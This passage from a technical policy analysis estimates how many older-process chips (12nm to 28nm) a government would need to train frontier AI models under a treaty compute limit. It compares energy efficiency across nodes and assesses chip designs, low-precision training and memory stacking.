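| 3 | 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> (84,700) | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> (49,000) | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> (6,100) |
| 5 | 5.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> (13,500) | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> (5,400) | 6.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> (170) |

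If progress reduces the number of chips needed by a factor of six each year instead of three, the estimates differ by a factor of eight after three years. An H100 is faster than a V100 by about the same factor, so an error in the assumed rate of progress can matter as much as the choice between a 12nm chip and a leading-node one.

If the trend did continue, any fixed limit would eventually be too high. With the compute needed falling threefold each year, in under six years training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and within ten it would take less than the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel keep lowering the limit, using broad tests of ability to decide how far. But a lower limit would also require searching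 for smaller clusters.

The later rows of the table are unreliable because the rate of progress behind them is an average over an uneven history. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A few years without such an invention would leave the number of chips needed far above the trend, and another one could put it well below with little warning.

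The savings may also depend on the size of the run. A method that helps mainly in enormous runs does little for a project limited to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. In that case, the average rate would overstate how far a government could shrink a frontier run to fit its older chips. It isn't safe to assume that a model trained with 1/27 of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would match Grok 4 at everything.

Reducing the FLOP needed for training can also increase the need for memory, which older chips have less of. Mixture-of-experts models such as GShard save computation but have many more parameters to store. By Baidu's memory estimate, a model of GShard's size would fill more than 230 V100s with 32 GB each, compared with 66 for GPT-3. The design requires less arithmetic, which adding V100s helps with, but depends more on memory and the links between chips.

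### What a ban on research would change

A treaty might slow this progress by restricting research that makes general AI more capable, as Scher and colleagues propose. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved methods. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate tracking key researchers as technically ready now, but think that defining and prohibiting the dangerous research still needs significant work.

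A ban could not take back what researchers have already published. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote the proposal. At a threefold reduction each year, the computing power needed for a training run would fall by a further factor of three to nine before the ban began. A hidden programme could also continue its own research. It would have fewer people and less computing power for experiments than the open field has today, so it would probably progress more slowly, but there is no good basis for saying by how much.

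If the ban worked, it would also make very long training runs more worthwhile, because developers would gain less by waiting for better methods. While methods are improving, a developer with a fixed set of chips and a deadline does better to wait than to start a very long run at once. If training efficiency triples each year, the best run length is about 11 months (one year divided by the natural logarithm of three). A developer with two years who waited 13 months and then trained for 11 would get about 50% more out of the same chips than one who trained the whole time with today's methods. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the best run length falls to under seven months.

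Once progress stops, that reason for waiting disappears, and slow chips become more useful because their owner can run them for longer. Suppose a ban froze progress two years after the Grok 4 estimate, when matching that model would take 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A 100-day run would need 147,000 V100s. A two-year run would need about 20,000, if the government could keep them working together for that long.

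## How much computing per watt does an older process lose?

The 20,000 V100s in that last example would draw 6 megawatts at their rated 300 watts each. H100s with the same total peak speed would draw less than 2 megawatts. Part of the gap comes from the manufacturing process and part from five years of better chip design. A government with an old fab could copy some of the design improvements, but it would still lose the efficiency that comes from the newer process.

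### Where the energy goes

Each time a transistor switches on or off, a small capacitance in its gate and the wire attached to it charges or discharges. The energy this takes is proportional to

*C × V*<sup>2</sup>

where *C* is the capacitance and *V* is the supply voltage. Halving the capacitance halves the energy, but halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter.

For decades, chipmakers reduced every dimension of the transistor and its supply voltage by the same factor, *S*, a practice called Dennard scaling after the engineer Robert Dennard. Capacitance then fell by *S* and the square of the voltage by *S*<sup>2</sup>, so the energy per switch fell by *S*<sup>3</sup>, according to lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame. Shrinking a transistor to 70% of its former dimensions saved about two-thirds of the energy. If the voltage stays the same, the same shrink saves only 30%.

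Supply voltage stopped falling so quickly because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. To keep a chip fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too, which lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. *DeepScaleTool* (Sarangi and Baas, 2021), a scaling calculator fitted to Intel's published data, gives a fourfold energy saving between 130nm and 45nm, where full Dennard scaling would have given a factor of 24. The slowdown therefore began before any of the nodes considered here.

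The FinFET recovered some of the lost efficiency. TSMC (2014) said its improved 16nm FinFET process used 50% less power than its planar 20nm process at the same speed. The two processes share the same metal wiring, according to a copy of TSMC's product description in StatNano's *16FF+ (FinFET Plus)* (2016), so the saving must have come almost entirely from the transistor. A 28nm planar chip lacks FinFETs, which is a large part of why it does so much less computing per watt than a 16nm one.

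Wires have improved more slowly than transistors. They also have capacitance, so sending a signal takes more energy the farther it travels. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a 2023 analysis, cites a 2004 finding that wires accounted for roughly half of a processor's switching power, and says their share has probably grown since. *Exstill* (2026) summarises figures from Google engineers showing how much the energy per operation fell between 45nm and 7nm. It fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 for arithmetic, 1.3 to 2.4 for reading a small block of on-chip memory, and less than 2 for driving a signal along a given length of wire.

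Fetching data from a separate memory chip takes far more energy than arithmetic. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally lists 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit multiplication at 45nm and 640 for reading 32 bits from ordinary memory. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), a 32-bit multiplication at 7nm took about a third as much energy as at 45nm, but the energy needed to read ordinary DDR memory had not changed. Memory chips have their own manufacturing processes, so a government that could get the same memory for an older processor would use no more energy to read it.

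### What changes if only the process changes

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* that argues for specialised 12nm AI chips, estimates how one circuit would change between nodes. All values are relative to 12nm, and delay is the time the circuit takes to respond.

| | 16nm | 12nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
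| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The article doesn't define "power" in this table, and the two possible meanings give energy ratios that differ by a factor of two. If every circuit runs at the same clock speed, energy per operation is proportional to power, and a 12nm chip uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation as a 5nm chip. If each circuit runs at its own top speed, energy per operation is power multiplied by delay, and the ratio is 4.6. The first reading is more likely, because the article says it scales chips at equal frequency and because the second reading would make the gain from 16nm to 7nm larger than even TSMC claims.

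Even on that reading, the table probably understates how much computing per watt older processes lose. It draws partly on scaling equations that Stillmaker and Baas published in 2017. Sarangi and Baas found that those equations predicted a 9% cut in power from 10nm to 7nm, whereas TSMC's data showed a 35% cut. The table also shows no power saving between 5nm and 3nm, which is suspicious.

TSMC's own claims extend the comparison to 28nm. According to StatNano's copy of TSMC's product text, 16nm chips use 70% less power than 28nm chips. TSMC's 2018 annual report gives a further 65% cut from 16nm to 7nm, although Cadence, a design-software company, reported 58% against a cheaper version of the 16nm process. In its 2017 annual report, before 5nm production had started, TSMC expected a 30% cut from 7nm to 5nm.

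| Step | Cut in power | Energy ratio, old to new |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm to 16nm | 70% | 3.3 |
| 16nm to 7nm | 58–65% | 2.4–2.9 |
| 7nm to 5nm | 30% | 1.4 |
| **16nm to 5nm, combined** | 71–76% | 3.4–4.1 |
| **28nm to 5nm, combined** | 91–93% | 11–14 |

Dividing the 16nm figure by the factor of 1.29 in *Defying Moore* gives a ratio of 2.6 to 3.2 for 12nm. The 16nm figure should also apply to a good 14nm process. Samsung made Apple's A9 phone processor at 14nm and TSMC made it at 16nm, and SemiWiki reports that the two versions drew very similar power. A less experienced fab's 14nm process might be less efficient.

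The 28nm figure is much less secure. A foundry has a commercial reason to quote its most favourable comparison, and multiplying several such claims compounds any exaggeration. TSMC's claims for the step from 20nm to 16nm also vary, from a 50% power saving in its 2014 announcement to 60% in the product text. Calculating through 22nm instead gives a smaller gain. TSMC claimed a saving of just over 30% from 28nm to one version of its 22nm process, and 55% from another 22nm version to a low-power 12nm process. Together, these figures imply that a 28nm chip uses 3.2 times as much power as a 12nm chip, compared with 4.3 times by the first route.

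Google's figures conflict with TSMC's more seriously. They show the energy used per arithmetic operation falling by a factor of at most 4.3 between 45nm and 7nm, whereas TSMC's claims imply a factor of about 8 to 9.5 from 28nm, a much later starting point. Voltage probably explains the difference. TSMC compares power at equal speed, so the newer circuit can run at a lower voltage instead of running faster. Chip designers usually use some of the improvement to increase speed, which leaves less for saving energy.

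Dally describes a 5nm test chip that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts and 152 to 1,760 MHz. By the *C × V*<sup>2</sup> rule, the chip uses about a fifth as much switching energy at its lowest voltage as at its highest, but it runs at less than a tenth of its top speed. Owners of older chips can also save electricity by running more of them at lower voltage and speed. Leakage limits the savings, because a slower chip leaks for longer during each calculation.

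Some published comparisons are far higher than any of these. Gianfagna's *TSMC Unveils the World's Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM* (2024) reports that energy efficiency improved more than 140 times between 28nm and 2nm. Extending TSMC's 5nm ratio with two more 30% power cuts would give only about 28 times. The larger figure must therefore count something besides power at equal speed, so it isn't a sound basis for estimating how much computing per watt a 28nm accelerator would lose.

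### What real chips deliver

As a check on the process figures, the next table compares complete accelerators by their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of FLOP/s (TFLOP/s), per watt of rated power.

| Chip | Process | Peak TFLOP/s | Watts | TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v3 | 16nm | 123 | 450 | 0.27 |
| V100 | 12nm | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
| H100, 700 W version | 5nm-class | 989 | 700 | 1.41 |
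| H100, 350 W version | 5nm-class | 756 | 350 | 2.16 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4nm | about 2,500 | about 1,000 | about 2.5 |
| Google Ironwood | leading node | 2,307 | about 1,100 | about 2.1 |

The last two rows involve some inference. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) lists 10,000 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic for the B200, a 2024 accelerator. That figure appears to include a doubling for sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Ordinary 16-bit speed would be a quarter of it, after halving once to remove the sparsity gain and again for 16-bit arithmetic. The wattage is Epoch AI's rounded figure for current AI chips.

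Ironwood has been generally available since late 2025. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts its power at roughly 600 watts, which would give 3.8 TFLOP/s per watt. Google's own data point to a higher wattage. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues list the relative power ratings of whole pods. Dividing each rating by the number of chips in the pod gives Ironwood about 2.4 times the power of a TPU v3, or roughly 1,100 watts.

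The 700-watt H100 does 3.4 times as much computing per watt as the V100, and the B200 does about six times as much. But the 350-watt H100 does 1.5 times as much per watt as the 700-watt version, because it runs at about three-quarters of the speed on half the power. That gap is larger than the improvement TSMC claimed for the entire step from 7nm to 5nm. A difference between two products can therefore reflect the power limits their makers chose as much as the manufacturing process.

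Google's TPUs give a cleaner comparison because their basic design has changed little. Pod performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.8 from TPU v2 to v3, although both are 16nm chips. It rose by another factor of 2.7 with TPU v4, a 7nm chip. That second gain is within the range of 2.4 to 2.9 from the foundry claims. The next training chip, TPU v5p, improved on v4 by only 6%. Ironwood then improved on v5p by a factor of 2.8 in 16-bit arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues show a gain twice that size because they count Ironwood's faster 8-bit mode.

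Chips made on the same process can also differ greatly in power use. *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on that chip, discusses why Nvidia's A100, also made at 7nm, drew 30–90% more power than the TPU. The TPU has four times as much on-chip memory, so it can move data more efficiently, in larger blocks. Its multiplying circuits also use each input they receive 128 times, compared with four times in the A100. Google's engineers thought these and other differences could explain the gap, but they couldn't say definitively how much each contributed.

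At 28nm, design made an even bigger difference. Nvidia's K20X, from 2012, reached 3.94 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Dally's figures imply that it drew about 250 watts, a quarter of the B200's power, so it delivered about 0.016 TFLOP/s per watt. The V100 delivers 26 times as much per watt, but it uses 16-bit numbers and has special circuits for matrices. Google's first TPU, also a 28nm chip, had 30 times the performance per watt of contemporary graphics chips when running trained networks. It worked with 8-bit integers and couldn't train models, so its speed doesn't belong in the table.

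These are peak ratings. In training, GPT-3 averaged only about 0.07 TFLOP/s per watt and LaMDA roughly 0.22, a difference about as large as the one between 12nm and 5nm chips.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Dally calculated that Nvidia's chips became about 1,000 times faster at AI between the K20X and the H100. He divided the gain into four factors and attributed only a small part of it to the manufacturing process. His 2024 update extended the breakdown to the B200.

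| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger die area | – | 2× |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000× | 4,800× |

"Complex instructions" are commands that make a chip do many calculations at once. At 45nm, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its data uses about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. An instruction that multiplies small matrices does so many calculations that this overhead falls to 22% of the energy used for the calculations. Designers can use such instructions at 28nm as well as at 5nm.

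*Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's post on Nvidia's blog, explains that the thousandfold figure measures the speed of one chip at inference. The breakdown therefore doesn't show that an H100 made on a 28nm process would lose only a factor of 2.5 in computing per watt. In the 2024 version, speed rose 5,000 times but efficiency only 1,250 times, because the chips drew four times as much power. The Next Platform also describes the factor of 2.5 as covering both smaller transistors and higher clock speeds, and higher clock speeds usually use more energy.

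The breakdown also doesn't separately count the benefit of the extra space that newer processes created. A 5nm chip fits about ten times as many transistors into a given area as a 28nm chip, according to density figures from TSMC and *Defying Moore*. Nvidia used much of that space for the matrix circuits that Dally counts under instructions. A 28nm chip of the same size could use the same instructions but would have far fewer circuits to carry them out. This reduces speed per chip more than computing per watt, because a developer can add chips, although data then has to travel farther between them.

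### The penalty at each node

The table below gives the estimated energy penalty if engineers remade a 5nm-class design on each older process, with the same number format and broadly the same circuits. The last column applies the penalty to the 700-watt H100.

| Process | Energy per operation, 5nm-class = 1 | Working figure | H100 design, TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12nm | 1.5–3 | 2.5 | 0.5–0.9 |
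| 16nm and 14nm | 2–4 | 3 | 0.35–0.7 |
| 28nm planar | 3–12 | 6 | 0.12–0.5 |

The upper ends of the ranges follow TSMC's claims, with some allowance at 28nm for exaggeration. The lower ends involve more judgement and reflect Google's evidence that wires and on-chip memory gain much less from newer processes than arithmetic does. The 28nm range is wide because the two kinds of evidence differ most there, and no one has built a modern training accelerator at 28nm that could show which is closer.

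At the working figure for 12nm, process accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the H100's 3.4-fold gain in computing per watt over the V100. The remaining factor of about 1.4 would come from design and from how hard Nvidia chose to run each chip. Epoch AI finds that the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, but TSMC claimed a factor of only 1.4 for the move from 7nm to 5nm, so most of that gain must have come from something other than process.

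These penalties are relative to 5nm-class chips, but TSMC began volume production at 2nm in late 2025. TSMC says its 2nm process uses 25–30% less power than its 3nm process at the same speed, according to Taiwan News. Compared with a 2nm accelerator, each older node would therefore be at least 1.3 to 1.4 times further behind than the table shows.

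## Can better chip design recover the loss?

The V100's efficiency figures reflect both an old process and an old design. Nvidia released the chip in 2017, and a government with a 12nm production line today could use what engineers have since learned about designing AI chips. But the V100 already has some of the most valuable design improvements, and others work only for inference, not for training.

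### Larger matrix units

The V100's matrix instructions already avoid most of the energy overhead of fetching and decoding instructions. In Dally's figures, the remaining overhead is 22% of the energy used by the calculations themselves, falling to 16% in Nvidia's later 8-bit version. Eliminating the overhead completely would therefore cut the energy of a V100 matrix instruction by only 18%.

Bigger matrix units, like those in Google's TPUs, can also save energy by using each number more times after reading it. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes about 5 picojoules, while reading it from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip takes 50. These savings apply to training as well as inference, since both consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

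### Fewer bits per number

Storing numbers in fewer bits saves energy and space in every circuit that stores, moves or multiplies them. At 45nm, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules, compared with 1.1 picojoules for a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. The 8-bit circuit is also about a sixth of the size. A whole chip gains less, partly because it has to add up the results at higher precision.

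Halving the number of bits used for each value usually doubles a chip's speed, and this doesn't require a newer manufacturing process. NorthPole, IBM's 12nm chip for running trained networks, does 2,048 operations per core per clock cycle with 8-bit integers and 4,096 with 4-bit integers, according to *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024).

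Low precision is harder to use in training because training makes many tiny corrections to the weights, and coarse rounding can erase them. Developers have largely solved the problem at 8 bits, and Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) calls 8-bit training "widely adopted".

Nvidia also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. A number in its 4-bit format can take only 15 values between −6 and 6, so each block of 16 numbers shares a factor that scales those values to fit. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, while the same model trained in 8-bit scored 62.62%. The 4-bit version did slightly worse at coding, and its prediction error, or loss, was about 1.5% higher by the end of training.

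This run used about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token, which is somewhat more than Gopher used. The model scored 76.6% on the original MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Better data and methods presumably explain most of that improvement, but the result shows that 4-bit arithmetic can work in a run close to MIRI's proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

The time saved by 4-bit training is less clear. Nvidia's newest chips multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones, but training failed when every layer used 4 bits. The researchers kept 16% of the main layers in 16-bit and stored the master copy of the weights in 32-bit. If the other 84% ran four times as fast, the main layers as a whole would run only 2.7 times as fast.

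Real gains can be much smaller. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in the same format was about 20% faster overall than 16-bit training. A larger model would probably gain more, because it spends a larger share of its training time on matrix multiplication. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares 4-bit methods on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

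A new 12nm training chip would therefore still need plenty of 16-bit and 32-bit circuitry. An inspector could reasonably assume that 8-bit training would make it up to twice as fast as the V100, but could not yet assume that 4-bit training would make it four times as fast.

### Sparsity and simpler circuits

Sparsity doubles the peak speed of Nvidia's chips, but only if two of every four weights are zero. Enflame, a Shanghai AI chip company, used zeros to save power instead. Liu and Feng (2021), in *AI Compute Chip from Enflame*, report that its computing circuits use 34–39% less power when half the values are zero.

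Developers usually choose which weights to drop after training a model, because it is hard to tell which ones are unnecessary while the weights are still changing. Sparsity is therefore mainly useful for inference, and the training estimates here leave it out.

Designers can also remove circuits that neural networks don't need. Managing instructions uses nearly all the energy in an ordinary processor. Dally estimates that one instruction on a 28nm Arm processor uses 250 picojoules, while the 16-bit addition it might carry out uses 0.032 picojoules. Graphics chips waste much less energy this way, but they still have large temporary storage and 64-bit arithmetic circuits that AI training hardly uses.

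MN-Core, a 12nm training chip from the Japanese company Preferred Networks and Kobe University, cuts control circuitry further than a graphics chip does. Its processing elements have no circuits of their own for tracking a program or decoding instructions. They all receive instructions from a host computer and work in step, which leaves more of the chip for arithmetic. This works for training, but software has to plan every movement of data in advance.

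NorthPole instead removes external memory and keeps the whole network in 224 MB of memory spread among its arithmetic circuits. This design suits inference on small models, but training needs far more memory. By Baidu's estimate, training a model the size of GPT-3 would fill the memory of about 9,400 NorthPole chips or 66 V100s.

### What newer 12nm chips have achieved

The table compares peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. The Enflame figures come from Liu and Feng. The MN-Core figures, including an estimated power draw, come from Preferred Networks.

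| Chip | Process | Peak TFLOP/s | Watts | TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12nm | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
| Enflame DTU 1.0 | 12nm | 80 | 225 | 0.36 |
| MN-Core | 12nm | 524 (four dies) | 500 | 1.05 |
| H100, 700 W version | 5nm-class | 989 | 700 | 1.41 |

Enflame's chip shows that a newer design isn't always better. GlobalFoundries (2019), which manufactured it, announced it as a data-centre training chip two years after the V100 came out, but it was slower than the V100 and did less computing per watt. It did 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 16-bit arithmetic. The Next Platform found nothing outlandish in the design and suggested that its main advantage over a graphics chip might be that it was Chinese.

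A specialised design can get more computing per watt out of a 12nm process. On paper, MN-Core does 2.5 times as much computing per watt as the V100, and about three-quarters as much as the 700-watt H100. However, it has four dies of about 800 mm² each, according to EDACafe's *Alchip Provides Supercomputer Processor Design Support*, and each die reaches 131 TFLOP/s, barely more than a V100. The design therefore saves electricity, but a fab would still have to make about as many dies as it would for V100s to supply the same computing power.

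Measurements of a complete machine support the efficiency claim. In TOP500's *November 2021* list, the MN-3 supercomputer, built from these chips, achieved 39.4 billion FLOP/s per watt, while the best machine using Nvidia's 7nm A100 achieved 34.0. The test solves a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence of speed in AI training. MN-3 later lost its lead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Steals AMD's Supercomputer Efficiency World Record* reports that a test system for the Frontier supercomputer, with AMD chips, held the record until a machine using H100s took it.

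NorthPole, a 12nm chip, has run inference on a small language model more energy-efficiently than newer chips. Appuswamy and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards and measured 42 tokens per second per watt. The best result from a graphics chip was 19, from Nvidia's 5nm L4. The paper's headline advantage of 72.7 times is over an H100 serving one user at a time, which is a very inefficient way to use an H100.

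Even the twofold advantage comes from a comparison that favours NorthPole. NorthPole used 4-bit numbers throughout, while the graphics chips had to use 16 bits for part of the work, and the comparison assumed that each graphics chip drew the same power however busy it was. IBM also trained the model in 16-bit arithmetic before converting it for NorthPole. Keeping everything on the chip helps less as models grow. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) calculates that gpt-oss-120B would need 440 NorthPole cards. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 60 GB, which fits in the memory of one H100.

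### The simulated chip that matches an H100

*Defying Moore*, the source of one of the node comparisons above, concludes that a specialised 12nm chip can match or beat AI chips made at 5nm or below. This is the most ambitious claim for 12nm. The researchers modelled and simulated their chip but did not build it.

They began by estimating how much a chip gains from a newer process alone. They divided a neural network's running time into operations limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays, and combined them in one formula:

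*speedup = 1 ÷ (r<sub>c</sub>/s<sub>c</sub> + r<sub>bw</sub>/s<sub>bw</sub> + r<sub>l</sub>/s<sub>l</sub>)*

Each *r* is the share of the running time for arithmetic (*c*), bandwidth (*bw*) or delays (*l*), and each *s* is how much faster that part becomes. For a move from 12nm to 3nm, the study assumes that arithmetic runs 14.5 times as fast on a die of the same size. Bandwidth-limited work runs no faster, because a 12nm chip can use the same HBM. If arithmetic takes 64% of the time, the whole job runs at most 2.9 times as fast at 3nm as at 12nm, or 2.6 times at 5nm.

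These figures depend heavily on the 64%. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and memory 10%, the formula would give a more than sixfold gain at 3nm. A government that couldn't get HBM for its 12nm chips would also fall further behind than the study suggests.

The researchers then designed a chip called Galileo, a grid of simple cores with wide arithmetic units. Small controllers send each core the data it will use, which cuts the traffic from cores requesting data. The researchers recorded the operations in a standard set of AI tests, fed them into a performance model of Galileo, and compared the results mainly with Nvidia's published scores. They sized two 12nm versions to compete with the A100 and H100.

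| | G7 and A100 (7nm) | G5 and H100 (5nm-class) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit TFLOP/s | 324 and 312 | 590 and 756 |
| Die area, mm² | 498 and 840 | 830 and 840 |
| Rated watts | 200 and 250 | 350 and 350 |
| Galileo's speed, inference | 2.5× | 1.4× |
| Galileo's speed, training | 2.2× | 1.1× |
| Galileo's energy efficiency, inference | 7× | 3.8× |
| Galileo's energy efficiency, training | 6× | 3.0× |

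The speeds are averages over image classification, object detection, speech recognition, recommendations, medical scans and BERT, an early language model. G5 trained BERT, the closest of these to a modern language model, more slowly than the H100 did. The study attributes this to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit arithmetic, which a 12nm chip could copy. That is plausible, but the study didn't simulate it.

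Comparing G5 with chips that companies have built gives more reason for doubt. G5 would have 4.5 times the 16-bit speed of an MN-Core die of nearly the same size, made on the same class of process. MN-Core uses some of its area for 64-bit arithmetic, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. NorthPole, also about 800 mm², does roughly 208 trillion 8-bit operations per second by DeBole and colleagues' figures, compared with 1,180 trillion for G5. Part of the difference is clock speed, since G5 would run at 2.4 GHz and NorthPole's figures imply about 0.4 GHz. Higher clock speeds usually use more energy, so G5's power rating is optimistic until someone builds the chip. G5 and the H100 have the same rated power, so the threefold gain in training efficiency comes from the study's energy model, not from those ratings.

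The study also covers only a single server, so it doesn't test whether thousands of Galileo chips could train one model. MN-Core's 2.5-fold gain over the V100 in computing per watt is a safer basis for a training estimate. Adding 8-bit arithmetic could raise that gain to about fivefold if it doubled the speed at the same power.

### Software and design tools

A new chip may run far below its potential for years while engineers improve its software. MN-3 went from 41% of its peak speed in June 2020 to 64% in November 2021, and its energy efficiency nearly doubled. Preferred Networks' *PFN’s MN-3 Tops Green500 List of World’s Most Energy-Efficient Supercomputers* (2021) attributes an intermediate gain to better software and an optimised system. According to Dally, software improvements also made Nvidia's existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast at standard training tests.

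*Defying Moore* calls software a significant hurdle, but notes that developers have more reason to overcome it where they can't buy alternatives. The paper says it typically takes about 18 months to get from a detailed circuit description to a working chip. Designers also rely on specialist suppliers. The design company Alchip did MN-Core's physical design and handled its production, and Enflame used software from Siemens's Mentor business to test the DTU, according to Siemens. Both kinds of supplier could give inspectors evidence of a chip project even if the inspectors haven't found the fab.

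### A smaller gap for a treaty than for a company

Designers of 5nm and 3nm chips can use all these methods too. Nvidia's H100 already has large matrix units, 8-bit training and sparsity, and its later chips add 4-bit arithmetic. If 8-bit training doubles the speed of a 12nm chip, it also doubles the speed of an H100, so the H100 would still be about eight times as fast as a V100-class chip with 8-bit arithmetic. Even *Defying Moore* accepts that matching raw computing power through design becomes harder as newer processes provide more transistors. Better design is therefore unlikely to make 12nm chips competitive for a company that must keep up with rivals using the newest hardware.

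A treaty limit, by contrast, is a fixed number of operations, so a faster design reduces the number of chips needed to reach it, however fast chips elsewhere have become. At 35% utilisation, a 100-day training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes 2,650 V100s, or about 1,300 new 12nm chips with twice the speed. Design makes much less practical difference at the highest proposed limit, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would still require 1.3 million of the new chips. The speed gap with leading chips would matter again if the treaty collapsed and both sides raced to train the strongest military AI.

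Lower precision also makes chips harder to count. The H100-equivalent in Scher and colleagues' draft is based on 16-bit speed, so two 12nm chips with the same 16-bit speed would get the same rating even if one could train twice as fast in 8-bit. Inspectors would need to know which number formats a chip supports, and how fast it runs in each, to work out how long the chip would take to reach the limit.

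## Can stacking, chiplets or wafer-sized chips make up for an older process?

Wei Shaojun's proposed 14nm design became a product in July 2026, when his company, the Shanghai start-up Dongfang Suanxin, launched the DF1000, an accelerator with memory bonded directly to its processor. The company claims a 16-bit speed just over half that of the H100. The design relies heavily on packaging, which can improve a chip without changing its transistors. A fab with an older process could also join several dies in one package or use a whole wafer as one processor, and each of the three methods relieves a different limit.

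| Method | Main limit it relieves | Main limits it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bonded to logic | Memory bandwidth | Energy per operation, heat |
| Several dies in one package | Maximum die size, yield of large dies | Energy per operation |
| A whole wafer as one processor | Links between chips | Energy per operation, memory capacity |

### Memory bonded to the processor

HBM sits beside the processor, so its data has to cross the processor's edges, which have room for only a few stacks. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by the American chip company d-Matrix, puts the limit at about 8 to 16 stacks per package. Memory above or below the processor can connect across the whole face of the die.

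A square grid of connections spaced a distance *p* apart fits 1 ÷ *p*<sup>2</sup> of them into each unit of area. d-Matrix's spacing of 36 micrometres gives about 770 connections per square millimetre, while a spacing of one micrometre, which hybrid bonding can approach, gives a million. The DF1000's connections are less than a micrometre apart, according to Sina's promotional account, *破局算力桎梏、架构换道超车* (2026). ServerNews reports a more modest benefit, with ten times as many vertical connections as conventional methods and five times the bandwidth for the same memory capacity.

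The short path also saves energy. In d-Matrix's figures, moving one bit takes about 0.37 picojoules in a stack and 2.4 with HBM. At the DF1000's claimed bandwidth of 6.4 TB per second, that comes to about 19 watts instead of 123.

Stacking's saving of roughly 100 watts is useful but small compared with the extra power an older process requires. At the efficiency of a 700-watt H100, delivering 520 trillion FLOP/s takes about 370 watts. The same design made at 14nm would need about 1,100 watts, given the threefold penalty estimated earlier. Stacking would offset about a seventh of that increase.

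Whether the added bandwidth makes a chip faster depends on the job. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes 2*n*<sup>3</sup> operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chip has to move at least 6*n*<sup>2</sup> bytes, two for each number in the two inputs and the result. It can therefore do up to *n* ÷ 3 operations per byte moved, or about 1,400 when *n* = 4,096. A V100 needs only 139 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, so more bandwidth would hardly speed up this multiplication.

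Training also includes steps that do little arithmetic on each number, and these would benefit from higher memory bandwidth. If a V100 spends a fifth of its time waiting for memory, raising its bandwidth from 0.9 to 6.4 TB per second would make the whole job about 21% faster. When generating text for a single user, the chip does only about one operation per byte of model weights it reads, so stacking helps inference much more than training.

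For a government without HBM, the alternative to stacking is ordinary memory, which has far less bandwidth and could leave even a training chip idle much of the time. There is better evidence that stacking could replace HBM for such a government than that it could replace a newer process.

Memory capacity may still be a problem. HotHardware reports that d-Matrix's stacked memory is much less dense than HBM, and the company plans 32 GB per card, no more than the larger V100 has. Developers would still have to split a large model across many cards during training.

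### Heat in a stack

Most of the heat in a stack comes from the logic, and the cooler touches only one side. If the logic is at the bottom, its heat has to pass through the memory to reach the cooler. d-Matrix puts the logic on top, against the cooler, according to Digital Citizen's *d Matrix Raptor 3D DRAM Targets 100 TB/s Bandwidth*. The electricity for the logic then has to come up through the memory, losing voltage on the way.

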